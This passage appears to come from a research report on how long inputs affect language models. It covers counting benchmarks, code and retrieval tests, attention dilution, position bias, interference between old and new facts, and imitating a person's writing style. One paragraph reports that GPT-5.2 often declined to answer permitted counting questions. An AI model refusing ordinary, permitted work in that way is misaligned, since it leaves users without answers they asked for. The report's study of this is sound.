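Tasks that use every line suffer most. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds prompts from short texts that are easy to classify, excluding any that two mid-range models both got wrong. One prompt might contain hundreds of text messages, each with a date and a user number but no label. The model has to say how many are spam, which of several users sent the most, or whether spam became more common after a given date.

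| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 | 53.5 | does not fit |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

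Newer models have replaced most of these. The size of the drop should not be taken as a measure of lost focus. Messages average 57 tokens each, so the shortest of these prompts holds about 130 messages and the longest about 2,100.

The scoring method also makes scores fall faster as the input gets longer. For questions with numerical answers, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count that is off by one scores 0.75 and a count that is off by two scores 0.56. Suppose half the messages are spam and a model overcounts them by 2%. In the short prompt, it is off by about one message and scores 0.75. In the long prompt, the same 2% is about 21 messages and scores 0.002. Questions about dates, users and labels do not have this problem, because only an exact answer counts at any length.

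In a further experiment, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to every message, so the models only had to select and count. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the model, and the gains were not consistently larger for longer prompts. The models could classify the messages well enough, and most of their trouble was in keeping track of them.

In many of the failures, the model gave no answer rather than a wrong one. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of room for thinking and returned nothing in 64% of cases, although the prompt filled only a quarter of its window. Gemini 3 Pro did the same in 45% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 tended to label the messages one by one until it used up its tokens. In about a quarter of a sample of its attempts, its output also included arguments about whether the task was possible.

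GPT-5.2 often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. Overall, GPT-5 answered about 37% of all the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, but its skill at picking out the right poem did not carry over to counting. A user might reasonably prefer a refusal to a wrong total, but both lower the overall score equally.

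When Bertsch and colleagues raised GPT-5-nano's reasoning effort, its scores improved on short prompts but hardly changed on prompts longer than 64,000 tokens.

The second half of *Oolong* uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, so the researchers could ask models how many rolls an episode contained and check the answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7 on one episode (about 55,000 tokens) and 54.1 on three. GPT-5 fell from 58.7 to 36.5 over the same increase.

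### Summaries

Summarising draws on the whole text too, but the effect of length is hard to measure because two good summaries of the same forty leases may have hardly a sentence in common. Testers often use another model to mark the results. DRACO, a set of research-report tasks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, is marked this way. Changing the marking model can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of the systems stays the same. Comparing scores from two studies that used different markers therefore can't show how length affects summaries.

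The counting results are indirect evidence about summarising. A summary of customer reviews might state that most of them are negative, which implies a count. If a model gets such counts wrong when asked for them directly, there is little reason to trust them in a summary of equally long material.

### Code repositories

LongCodeEdit, a test introduced in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, puts many Python functions into one prompt and breaks one of them, for example by making a backup function report that a folder doesn't exist precisely when it does. The model has to find the broken function and repair it. The best models of 2025 scored around 90% on shorter prompts. In a harder version, which leaves out the code that checks each function, models scored only 60% to 70% at 8,000 tokens. Most failures came from not finding the bug, and repairing it was comparatively easy. Without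 the checks, a model may see faults in working functions, which then act as distractors.

The newest figures come from ProgramBench, the only test in the long-context section of the Fable 5.1 card. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must write code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to large systems such as the SQLite database. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5.

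Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because some runs filled the whole million-token window. But it published a single score for all lengths, so readers can't tell whether performance declined in the longest runs. Much of the context in these runs is the model's own earlier work, so the test resembles agent work more than reading an existing repository.

### Where more text helps

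The clearest gains come from many-shot in-context learning, in which the prompt contains hundreds or thousands of worked examples instead of a handful. Suppose a company sorts customer messages into seventy categories. Five examples can cover at most five categories, while a thousand can show each one about fourteen times. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reported large improvements on a wide range of tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On some tasks, including a set of competition mathematics problems, scores rose and then fell as the number of examples grew, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

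*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), by Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, suggests one reason why the gains flatten. On sorting tasks with many categories, accuracy kept rising into the thousands of examples, but most of the benefit seemed to come from the model looking back at the examples most similar to the new item. Once the prompt contains a close match for nearly every message, another thousand examples add little. Grouping the examples by category lowered accuracy, so their order matters as well as their number. Both studies used models from 2024, and the size of the gain may well be different now.

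A long text can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. LongBench v2 consists of 503 multiple-choice questions on inputs from 8,000 to about 2 million words, including code repositories, long dialogues and sets of documents. In one item, the model has to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a grammar of about a million characters. Training data contains so little Kalamang that a model could hardly do better than guess without the grammar.

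Belcak and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8% on LongBench v2 and Opus 4.5 scored 68.0%. In a second run, which limited the models to 16,000 tokens at a time, they scored 72.6% and 67.6%. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 4.5 processed an average of about 559,000 tokens per question in the first run, almost three times what it can hold, so it must have worked in several passes there too. Still, a model may need little of a long text at once. On the Kalamang item, Opus 4.5 searched the grammar for a word from the sentence, read the 36 lines around it and then looked up related passages.

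GPT-5 answered questions about *Critical Role* transcripts less accurately when it had to search them than when it had the full text in its context. Bertsch and colleagues gave it a search tool and up to five steps, and it scored 16 points lower on one episode and 18 points lower on two. The tool only matched words in single lines of dialogue, so a better one might narrow the gap. But no search term finds every dice roll and its outcome, because rolls appear throughout an episode in varied wording and the players sometimes revise what happened afterwards. With only the episode number, the best run answered 6 out of 100 questions correctly, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about the show in training.

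### Effective context length

Researchers often report a model's effective context length alongside the size of its window. This is the longest input at which the model still reaches a chosen pass mark on a given test. For the RULER test, Hsieh and colleagues set the pass mark at the score that Llama 2 7B, an older model, achieved with 4,000 tokens.

*Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* uses a looser standard, that performance stays "high and stable", and applies it to LongCodeEdit at up to 128,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 met the standard at every length tested. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped meeting it between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Grok 4 Fast, which had a window of 2 million, between 32,000 and 64,000. These results are now dated, and they were always imprecise because each length had only 20 problems, so a single problem moves the score by five points.

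A model's effective context length can vary widely between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro still performed well at 128,000 tokens on LongCodeEdit, but its score on *Oolong*'s counting questions fell from 88.1 to 69.8 as the input grew from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens.

The pass mark matters just as much, and it can even change which model comes out ahead. Applying four different marks to the *Oolong* scores gives these effective lengths, in tokens:

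| Pass mark | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 16,000 | 8,000 | never reached |
| 70 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 60 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| 48 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |

GPT-5's effective length is four times that of Claude Sonnet 4 when the pass mark is 70, but only half when it is 48, because Sonnet 4's scores start lower and decline more slowly as input grows.

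A tester also has to decide whether a nearly complete answer counts. In Counting-Stars, the model must find 32 marked numbers in a text of up to 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average score of 99.3%, but only 76.6% of its answers were perfect. A model that gets each number right 99.3% of the time, independently of the others, will get all 32 right only about 80% of the time. The share of perfect answers is the more useful figure for a landlord who needs every notice period to be correct.

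The table gives the direction of the effect for each kind of task and the newest model behind the evidence.

| Task | Effect of longer input | Strength of evidence | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact that shares words with the question | Usually little or no loss in leading models | Strong, with one unexplained low score | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Telling lookalikes apart | Probably a loss, which grows with the number of lookalikes | Moderate | GPT-5.2 |
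| Joining a few plain facts | Little loss up to about 200,000 tokens | Moderate | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Joining facts whose order matters | Clear loss | Moderate, from averages over several lengths | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Following links step by step | Clear loss by 1 million tokens | Moderate, since the network also grows | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Answering questions on sets of real reports | No detectable loss in the newer of two models | Weak, from 100 questions | GPT-5.6 Sol |
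| Counting over everything | Large loss | Strong on direction, weaker on size | Gemma 4 31B |
| Summarising | Unclear | Weak | Models of 2024 |
| Working on a code repository | Loss in many 2025 models, unclear in newer ones | Weak | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Learning from many examples | Gain, which flattens and sometimes reverses | Moderate, but old | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Answering from details spread through a whole text | Gain over a simple search | Moderate, from one model | GPT-5 |

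## Why would a model that can read everything lose focus?

Distance alone doesn't stop a model from attending to text, so something else must explain why it overlooks a clause. Researchers have proposed five main explanations. The relevant text may get too small a share of attention, sit in a bad position, or compete with older versions of the same text. Training may have included too little text that required long-range reading. Or the model may continue whatever pattern fills its context. Several of these causes can operate at once, and most direct measurements come from small models.

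### Attention dilution

Behind each attention weight is a score for how well the token matches what the current position needs. A formula called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(score i) ÷ [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score n)]

Here n is the number of tokens, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Since exp(x) is always positive, every token gets some of the weight, and every added token makes the sum in the brackets larger.

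*Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) shows that when only the irrelevant text grows, the relevant tokens' combined share of attention falls towards zero as 1/n, where n is the context length. The theorem assumes that the number of relevant tokens is fixed and that relevant and irrelevant tokens have separate score distributions, which don't change with length. The relevant tokens' part of the softmax sum then stays about the same size while the whole sum grows in proportion to n. Their share falls even if they score higher on average. Gu offers the theorem as an explanation for why models did worse on personalisation and privacy questions as contexts grew.

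Suppose ten relevant tokens each score 5 points higher than every other token. Each gets exp(5), or about 148.4, times as much attention as an ordinary token, so the ten together weigh as much as 1,484 ordinary tokens. They get 1,484/2,484, or 60%, of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.15% when there are a million. To get back to 60%, the gap would have to grow by ln(1,000), or about 6.9 points, which multiplies the ten tokens' weight by 1,000.

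| Other tokens | Share with a gap of 5 | Share with a gap of 11.9 | Share with a gap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.5% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 60% | 97% |

With a gap of 15, the theorem still holds, but the share would not fall below half until the context had about 33 million other tokens. The theorem shows that the share eventually falls, but not whether the trouble starts at a thousand tokens or far beyond any existing context window. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that, in general, the gap must grow with the logarithm of the context length, and calls this a steep requirement. The requirement seems fairly mild, since ten times as much text raises the necessary gap by only 2.3 points.

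Needle tests suggest that good models meet it. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), OpenAI reported 100% recall for GPT-4.1 with a needle anywhere in a million tokens. That score would be hard to explain if the model's gap were small and fixed, as in the second column of the table. Either the gap is large to begin with, or it widens as the context grows, or later layers make up for a small share. Needles are easy to spot, though, and a clause that only loosely matches the question may have a much smaller gap.

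The theorem also covers only a single layer with one set of attention weights, while a real model has dozens of layers, each with many sets (called heads). Later layers can repair some of the damage. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) shows that if dilution makes a useful signal fainter without changing its direction, a standard rescaling step after attention can restore it to full strength. But depth can also hurt, because each layer usually adds its output to a running total, so an early layer's contribution becomes a smaller part of the input to late layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that this matters for long contexts because evidence from far back usually enters that total in early layers.

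An earlier result does not fit the dilution explanation. Du and colleagues masked their padding so that it received no attention, and small models still lost accuracy.

### Dilution inside working models

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a small model, with 0.6 billion weights, to read a collection of documents and identify the one that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time, then tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000 documents, the largest of which held about a million tokens.

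In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document supplied 91% of the attention output when there were 500 documents, but only 1% when there were 10,000. The total output shrank by only about a third, so irrelevant documents had taken the right one's place. Rescaling the output cannot fix this, because it would amplify the irrelevant documents' contribution.

If dilution causes the failures, countering it should restore the right answers. Gollapudi and colleagues tried two remedies. One multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, which widens the gaps between them as the collection grows. The other keeps the 256 best-scoring documents and hides the rest from later layers. For comparison, they ran a conventional search program that scores each document against the query separately, so documents never compete for attention. The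 table shows how often each system put the right document first.

| System | Web searches, 500 documents | Web searches, 10,000 | Encyclopedia questions, 500 | Encyclopedia questions, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 95.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| With logarithmic scaling | 95.5% | 16.5% | 96.5% | 56.8% |
| With a shortlist | 96.0% | 18.8% | 98.2% | 78.5% |
| Conventional search | 95.5% | 20.2% | 99.0% | 79.5% |

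Both remedies worked, which is good evidence that dilution harmed this model's performance. The last row shows that dilution did not cause the whole decline. On the web searches, conventional search also fell by 75 points, because the larger collection contained many more near-misses. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same searches. Gollapudi and colleagues treat this as the same collapse, but the drop is so close to that of conventional search that the harder search task may explain nearly all of it.

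Gu's assumption of fixed scores failed here too, and in the harmful direction, because the right document's own score fell as the collection grew. At least one head in the key layer ranked the right document first for 98% of queries with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000. Softmax could hardly give the right document a large share of attention if almost no head ranked it first.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, found a similar split between tasks. They trained models with 345 million weights on texts of about 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, a model with ordinary attention found none of the needles. Logarithmic scaling raised the result to 98%, though it made the attention scores only about 28% larger at that length. The scaled model reached 48% when the text contained lookalike needles, and 6% when it had to follow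 a chain of variables, compared with 54% on chains at the training length. Dilution explains the lost needles well, but it doesn't explain most of the failure on the chains.

Concentrated attention doesn't help a model if it falls on the wrong text. Hu and colleagues compared two designs that save computation by attending only to selected blocks of the context. In both, attention stayed about equally concentrated as the context grew to 64,000 tokens. At that length, one design ranked the block containing the needle (the text the model had to find) first in at least one layer for 98% of prompts. The other did so for 10%, and its answers were far worse.

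Some theory supports the idea of sharpening attention. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention learned with softmax must spread out as items are added, even when the task is just to pick the largest one. They suggested adjusting the sharpness while the model runs. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, built logarithmic scaling into the formula. A relevant token's part of the sum then grows as a power of n, the number of tokens, so it can keep up with the combined contribution of the others. Models trained this way from the start handled long contexts better, and existing models that switched gained some of the benefit.

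The right amount of sharpening depends on how many tokens score close to the top, as Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. Too little leaves the top-scoring tokens with similar weights, while too much collapses attention onto a few tokens. The right amount also differs between attention heads, according to *AdaRoPE* (2026), which scales each head separately. If a distractor has the highest score, sharpening gives it an even larger share of attention.

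### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the document came first or last and lowest in between. For GPT-3.5, it could fall by more than 20 points in the middle. A second task, looking up a value in a long list of labels, also gave uneven results. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts that no model examined in the 2023 study used information equally well at every position.

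Newer models show much less of this on the same kind of task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the answer at five positions among 20 documents, with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. Gaps of two or three points could be chance, but most models did slightly better when the answer was at either end, and chance would not produce such a regular pattern. DeepSeek-V4's gap rose to 6.2 points in Arabic. Letting the DeepSeek models think before answering further reduced the differences between positions.

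Twenty documents fill only a small part of a modern window, and tests with longer inputs give mixed results. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the fact sat exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly more accurate near the start and end than in the middle, where its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50%.

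How well a model finds and uses a problem in a long prompt depends heavily on the surrounding text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a whole school mathematics problem from the end of the prompt to the middle. When the surrounding text was encyclopedia and news text, four of the five older models lost little or no accuracy at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. When it was solved problems, the accuracy of one of those four, MiMo-v2-Flash, fell from 96% at the end of a 64,000-token prompt to 8% in the middle. Three of the four newer models barely changed with solved problems, but all four did badly when the surrounding problems were unsolved. The table gives the newer models' accuracy with unsolved problems at just 8,000 tokens.

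| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle | In the middle, with a copy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 98% |

Each figure comes from 50 problems, but drops this large are unlikely to be chance. It is less clear that position causes them. Among the older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% at the end, so the models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. A person given a page of unsolved problems might do the same unless the instructions were very clear. Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from similar questions could explain some of the effect.

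In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), accuracy also fell for evidence in the middle of user histories of more than 400,000 tokens. This dip appeared in every configuration tested, and a larger stored memory did not remove it. Models may do well on old facts partly because people tend to repeat lasting facts about themselves. By contrast, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports no detectable effect from placing rules at five different positions in a coding agent's instruction file, although a small effect could have been missed.

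The effect of position on accuracy also depends on how full the window is. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports a U-shape, with accuracy highest when the evidence is near the beginning or end, for inputs that fill up to about half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning fades, and accuracy mostly rises as the evidence gets closer to the end. An important instruction at the top of a nearly full context may therefore no longer benefit from its position.

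Part of the explanation may be architectural. Each token can attend only to those before it, so the first tokens are available to every later one and tend to collect attention whatever they contain. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reviews research on this effect, including an experiment in which Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues estimated how much attention each position received regardless of content and subtracted it. The models then made much better use of information in the middle of the context.

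### Old values and new ones

A context often contains several versions of the same fact. The landlord may change Harlow Bakery's notice period nine times in one long conversation and then ask for the current figure. When old memories get in the way of newer ones, psychologists call it proactive interference. Wang and Sun tested models for it in *Unable to Forget* (2025) by giving them a stream of updates to a set of labelled values and asking only for the latest value of each.

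Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Most wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped little. The right values appeared just before the question, where position effects should have favoured them, so the "lost in the middle" effect does not explain the errors.

The softmax formula suggests why this case is hard. Nine outdated statements about the bakery's notice period match the question as well as the current one does. If all ten got the same score, the current one would receive a tenth of the attention, and sharpening would change nothing because it only widens existing gaps between scores. The model has to use the order of the statements to tell them apart. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and Wang and Sun did not measure it inside a model.

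Old information seems to interfere with the recall of new information more than the reverse. *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models and found this pattern in every one, which is the opposite of what usually happens in people. Larger models were better at recalling old information despite newer information, and size explained about half of the variation between models. Size explained only 6% of the variation in how well models recalled new information despite older information. If that holds for current models, making them bigger will not do much to stop them from giving a notice period that has since been changed.

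Interference can also appear as false recognition. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on a ledger of 400 records, where it had to flag any code it had already seen. It wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes in the first 200 steps and 39 of 3,740 in the last 200. The growing number of similar codes would explain this, but the context was also getting longer, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

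### Too little practice at long range

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and distant text seldom helps. The sentence itself is usually enough to predict the word after "the Tenant shall pay the". Sun and colleagues (2021), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that longer contexts improved the prediction of only a few tokens. Even a very long training document may therefore give a model little practice at using information from page 2 to predict text on page 90.

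If the cause is too little relevant training, more of it should help without any change to the architecture. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral-7B on questions whose answers depended on passages of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some questions required two or more passages. This training largely removed the model's difficulty in using information from the middle of the context, so the architecture did not make that difficulty inevitable, at least for this model.

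Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, deliberately produced the U-shape through training. Tasks that required recall over long stretches made models favour the beginning of the context, tasks that mostly required recent items made them favour the end, and a mixture of the two produced the full curve. Architectures in which attention cannot reach later tokens strengthened the preference for the beginning. On this account, uneven use of the context is partly a sensible adaptation to the training tasks.

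Training on short texts can make a model worse at handling long ones. Hu and colleagues tracked a model with no built-in signal of token position as it trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average score at that length rose from 82.3% to 88.7%, while its average score at 128,000 tokens fell from 42.0% to 1.0%. Over the same period, a token's position became easier to read from the model's internal state, which suggests that the model had learned patterns tied to the length of its training texts.

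Most models have a built-in position signal, which can fail outside the range seen in training. The usual method rotates a token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position. Contexts longer than the training texts produce combinations of angles that were absent from training. One of Hu and colleagues' models found every needle at 8,000 tokens and none at 16,000. Adjusting the rotations, without retraining, brought it back to 99%. Commercial models are trained for longer contexts, so they should not fail so abruptly within their windows. But leading developers do not publish their training mixtures, so outsiders cannot count how many examples depend on text hundreds of thousands of tokens back.

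### Continuing the pattern

The last explanation starts from in-context learning, which models do well. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described one mechanism for it, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Bakery" followed "Harlow" earlier in the text, "Bakery" becomes more likely when "Harlow" appears again. More elaborate versions match loose similarities, such as the usual structure of a reply.

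This mechanism continues patterns whether or not the user wants them. If forty of a person's emails open with "Hi all" and never run past five lines, a draft that continues the pattern will match that person's style. The same tendency will produce another apology if twenty of the model's own replies have opened with one. As a context fills up, it contains more examples of both wanted and unwanted patterns. Style matching and unwanted repetition could therefore have a common cause. This is a hypothesis, and existing experiments test only whether the mechanism explains unwanted repetition.

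The most direct test is *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which examined attention in agents working through mazes, shopping sites and text games. Tokens in a new reply tended to attend to tokens at similar positions in earlier replies. For example, the tenth token tended to attend to tokens around the tenth position. As the history grew, the share of attention to the model's own replies kept rising, while the share to the user's side of the exchange stayed fairly stable.

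Wan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to avoid the habit. At each point in a task, they generated one action from the full history and another from only the recent part, and trained the model to prefer the second. The position-by-position attention fell by more than 10%, a larger drop than in attention to earlier replies in general. With full histories, the average score over eight kinds of task rose from 54.4 to 59.0. The same training did not raise Llama 3.1 8B's average in that setting, which went from 48.3 to 47.9.

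These results make imitation a plausible cause of some failures, but they don't prove it. The attention figures are averages over all the heads in the final layer, and a model can attend strongly to an old reply without copying it. The training may also have improved the model's choice of actions in other ways.

In the ledger task, the model also numbered each record, and it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the history. The model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each new message included a reminder of the correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. Either continuing a pattern or following a rule of adding one to the previous number would produce this behaviour, and Serval draws no conclusion about which the model was doing.

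Wan and colleagues found that as the history grew, attention to the model's own replies increased but attention to the user's side did not. A model may therefore not imitate both equally, which makes it harder to argue that repeating itself and copying the user's style have a common cause. One test would be to take a model trained against repeating itself and ask it to write in the style of a user's old emails. If the two behaviours have a common cause, the training should have made the model worse at matching the user's style.

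## Does more of a person's writing help a model write like them?

A few samples of a person's writing help a model write like that person. In experiments so far, the gains mostly stop at around five samples, but these experiments used only a small part of a modern context window. The results also depend on how researchers measure style, since every common measure also picks up things other than style.

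### How researchers measure a match

Suppose an assistant drafts an email for Priya, who works at a gas company, and a researcher wants to know whether it sounds like her. The researcher can use authorship attribution, which means training a classifier on emails by Priya and 149 colleagues, running it on the draft, and checking whether Priya is among its top five guesses. But if Priya is the only one who writes about pipelines, any email about pipelines will look like hers to the classifier, even if the style is wrong. Other ways of measuring stylistic similarity have weaknesses too.

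| Measure | What it checks | What it can mistake for style |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | Whether a classifier picks the right person out of a group | The person's usual topics |
| Authorship verification | Whether a classifier attributes two texts to the same person | Shared content, or a format that many people use |
| Stylistic distance | How far the draft's sentence lengths, punctuation and word choices are from the person's habits | Phrases copied from the samples |
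| AI-text detection | Whether the draft looks human | Any human-sounding style, even a stranger's |
| Word overlap | How many words the draft shares with what the person really wrote | The same facts in the same words |
| Human judges | Which of two texts sounds more like the person | Good writing, or a familiar subject |

### Five samples against none

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, applied the first four of these measures to imitations of about 400 ordinary people. They took real news articles, work emails, forum posts and blog entries, and had GPT-4.1 summarise each one. The model under test then wrote a new text, either from the summary alone or from the summary and five randomly chosen samples by the same person. Fixing the content makes it easier to see what the samples add. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the classifier's score on the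 people's genuine texts for comparison.

| Genre | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples | Attribution, genuine texts | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 97.4% |
| Work emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Forum posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% | 10.4% | 21.3% |

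Even when the model had seen none of a journalist's work, attribution put the right name in the top five 87.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This is probably because each journalist covers a particular subject, so the summary is enough to identify the author. Verification has a similar problem with emails, where 86% of the texts passed without any samples. So only the improvement from adding samples is good evidence that the model is imitating style.

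That improvement was large for emails. With GPT-4o, attribution rose from 28.6% to 59.7%, closing about 60% of the gap to the score for genuine emails. Imitations of forum posts and blogs stayed much further from genuine writing. Which of these two genres is harder to imitate depends on the measure, since the blog imitations did better on attribution and the forum post imitations did much better on verification.

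The detector GPTZero also still classed most of the imitations as machine-written. When Gemini had samples, 54% of its emails passed as human, up from 2% without them, but only about a fifth of its texts in the other genres did. For GPT-4o, the share was 17% for emails and below 1% for the other genres. GPTZero may be better at detecting OpenAI's models, so this difference is not good evidence that Gemini imitates people better.

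Wang and colleagues then varied the number of samples from two to ten, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so a lucky choice of samples could not explain a rise. All four measures barely changed. Since five samples had worked much better than none, most of the benefit seems to come from the first two.

Small models show a similar limit. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They got the best results with five, but give no figures for the other amounts. The models wrote paper titles and headlines and paraphrased tweets, and were scored on word overlap, so the result may not carry over to a long email. The paper suggests that further excerpts may add nothing new about the author, or may make the prompt too long for the model to use well. The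 second reason seems unlikely for tweets, because twenty tweets of 280 characters are only about 1,400 tokens.

### Which samples to choose

An assistant that can't include everything a person has written has to choose which texts to use. Choosing texts on the same subject as the new one made attribution much worse when Wang and colleagues tried it. They grouped each person's writing by topic and took all five samples from the group that matched the text to be written. On a smaller set of texts than before, average attribution across three models fell from 69.3% to 36.0% for emails and from 43.9% to 22.1% for blogs.

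The researchers' explanation is that samples on one topic show too little of the person's range. One reason to doubt this is that the measure based on stylistic distance hardly moved, going from 72.1% to 70.0% for emails and staying at 82.7% for blogs. This measure counts stylistic habits, so it should have changed more if the imitations had lost half of their resemblance to the person. The classifier may instead have relied on names, subjects or stock phrases that appeared in the random samples.

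Other ways of choosing what to give the model also helped on one measure and hurt on another. Samples about as long as the target text raised attribution for emails by two points but lowered the stylistic-distance score by eleven. Supplying up to 50 words from the opening of the real email made GPTZero rate the rest as more human but lowered attribution by nine points. A product team could make its assistant look better or worse at imitation by choosing a different measure.

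A study of newer models got better results with samples on the same subject. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano four samples of a person's writing and asked for a research abstract, a product review or a Reddit post. The four most relevant samples scored higher than four random ones in all 27 comparisons. But those comparisons measured word overlap, which a past review of a similar product can raise by supplying useful words as well as style. When a language model rated style on a five-point scale, relevant samples led by only 0.02 to 0.26 points. Even that rating partly reflects content, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, because the judge compared each text with what the person had actually written.

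Random samples had even less effect in this study, changing the style rating by between −0.01 and +0.24 points compared with no samples. This is a much weaker effect than the jump in attribution for emails, which may be because the measures, genres or models differed.

The same study tested whether a description of someone's style can replace the samples. The model first filled in a profile of 28 habits, such as hedging, sentence length and ways of closing an argument, with quotations as evidence. The profiles were often accurate. One predicted sentences averaging 24 words, and the author's next abstract averaged 25.5. Another included a reviewer's regular sign-off word for word. But the same abstract contained "we propose", which broke the profile's rule against personal pronouns. People don't always follow their own habits, so even a perfect profile could not predict exactly what they would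 write.

A model that wrote from the profile alone did worse in all 27 word-overlap comparisons than one that also had the four samples. It also did worse than a model that had only the samples and a simple instruction to work out the author's style before writing. The profile helped most with formatting in reviews, where the model scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher writing from the profile alone than from the samples. For Priya's assistant, this suggests that a stored note such as "short, friendly emails, no bullet points" is useful but a poor substitute for a few of the emails themselves.

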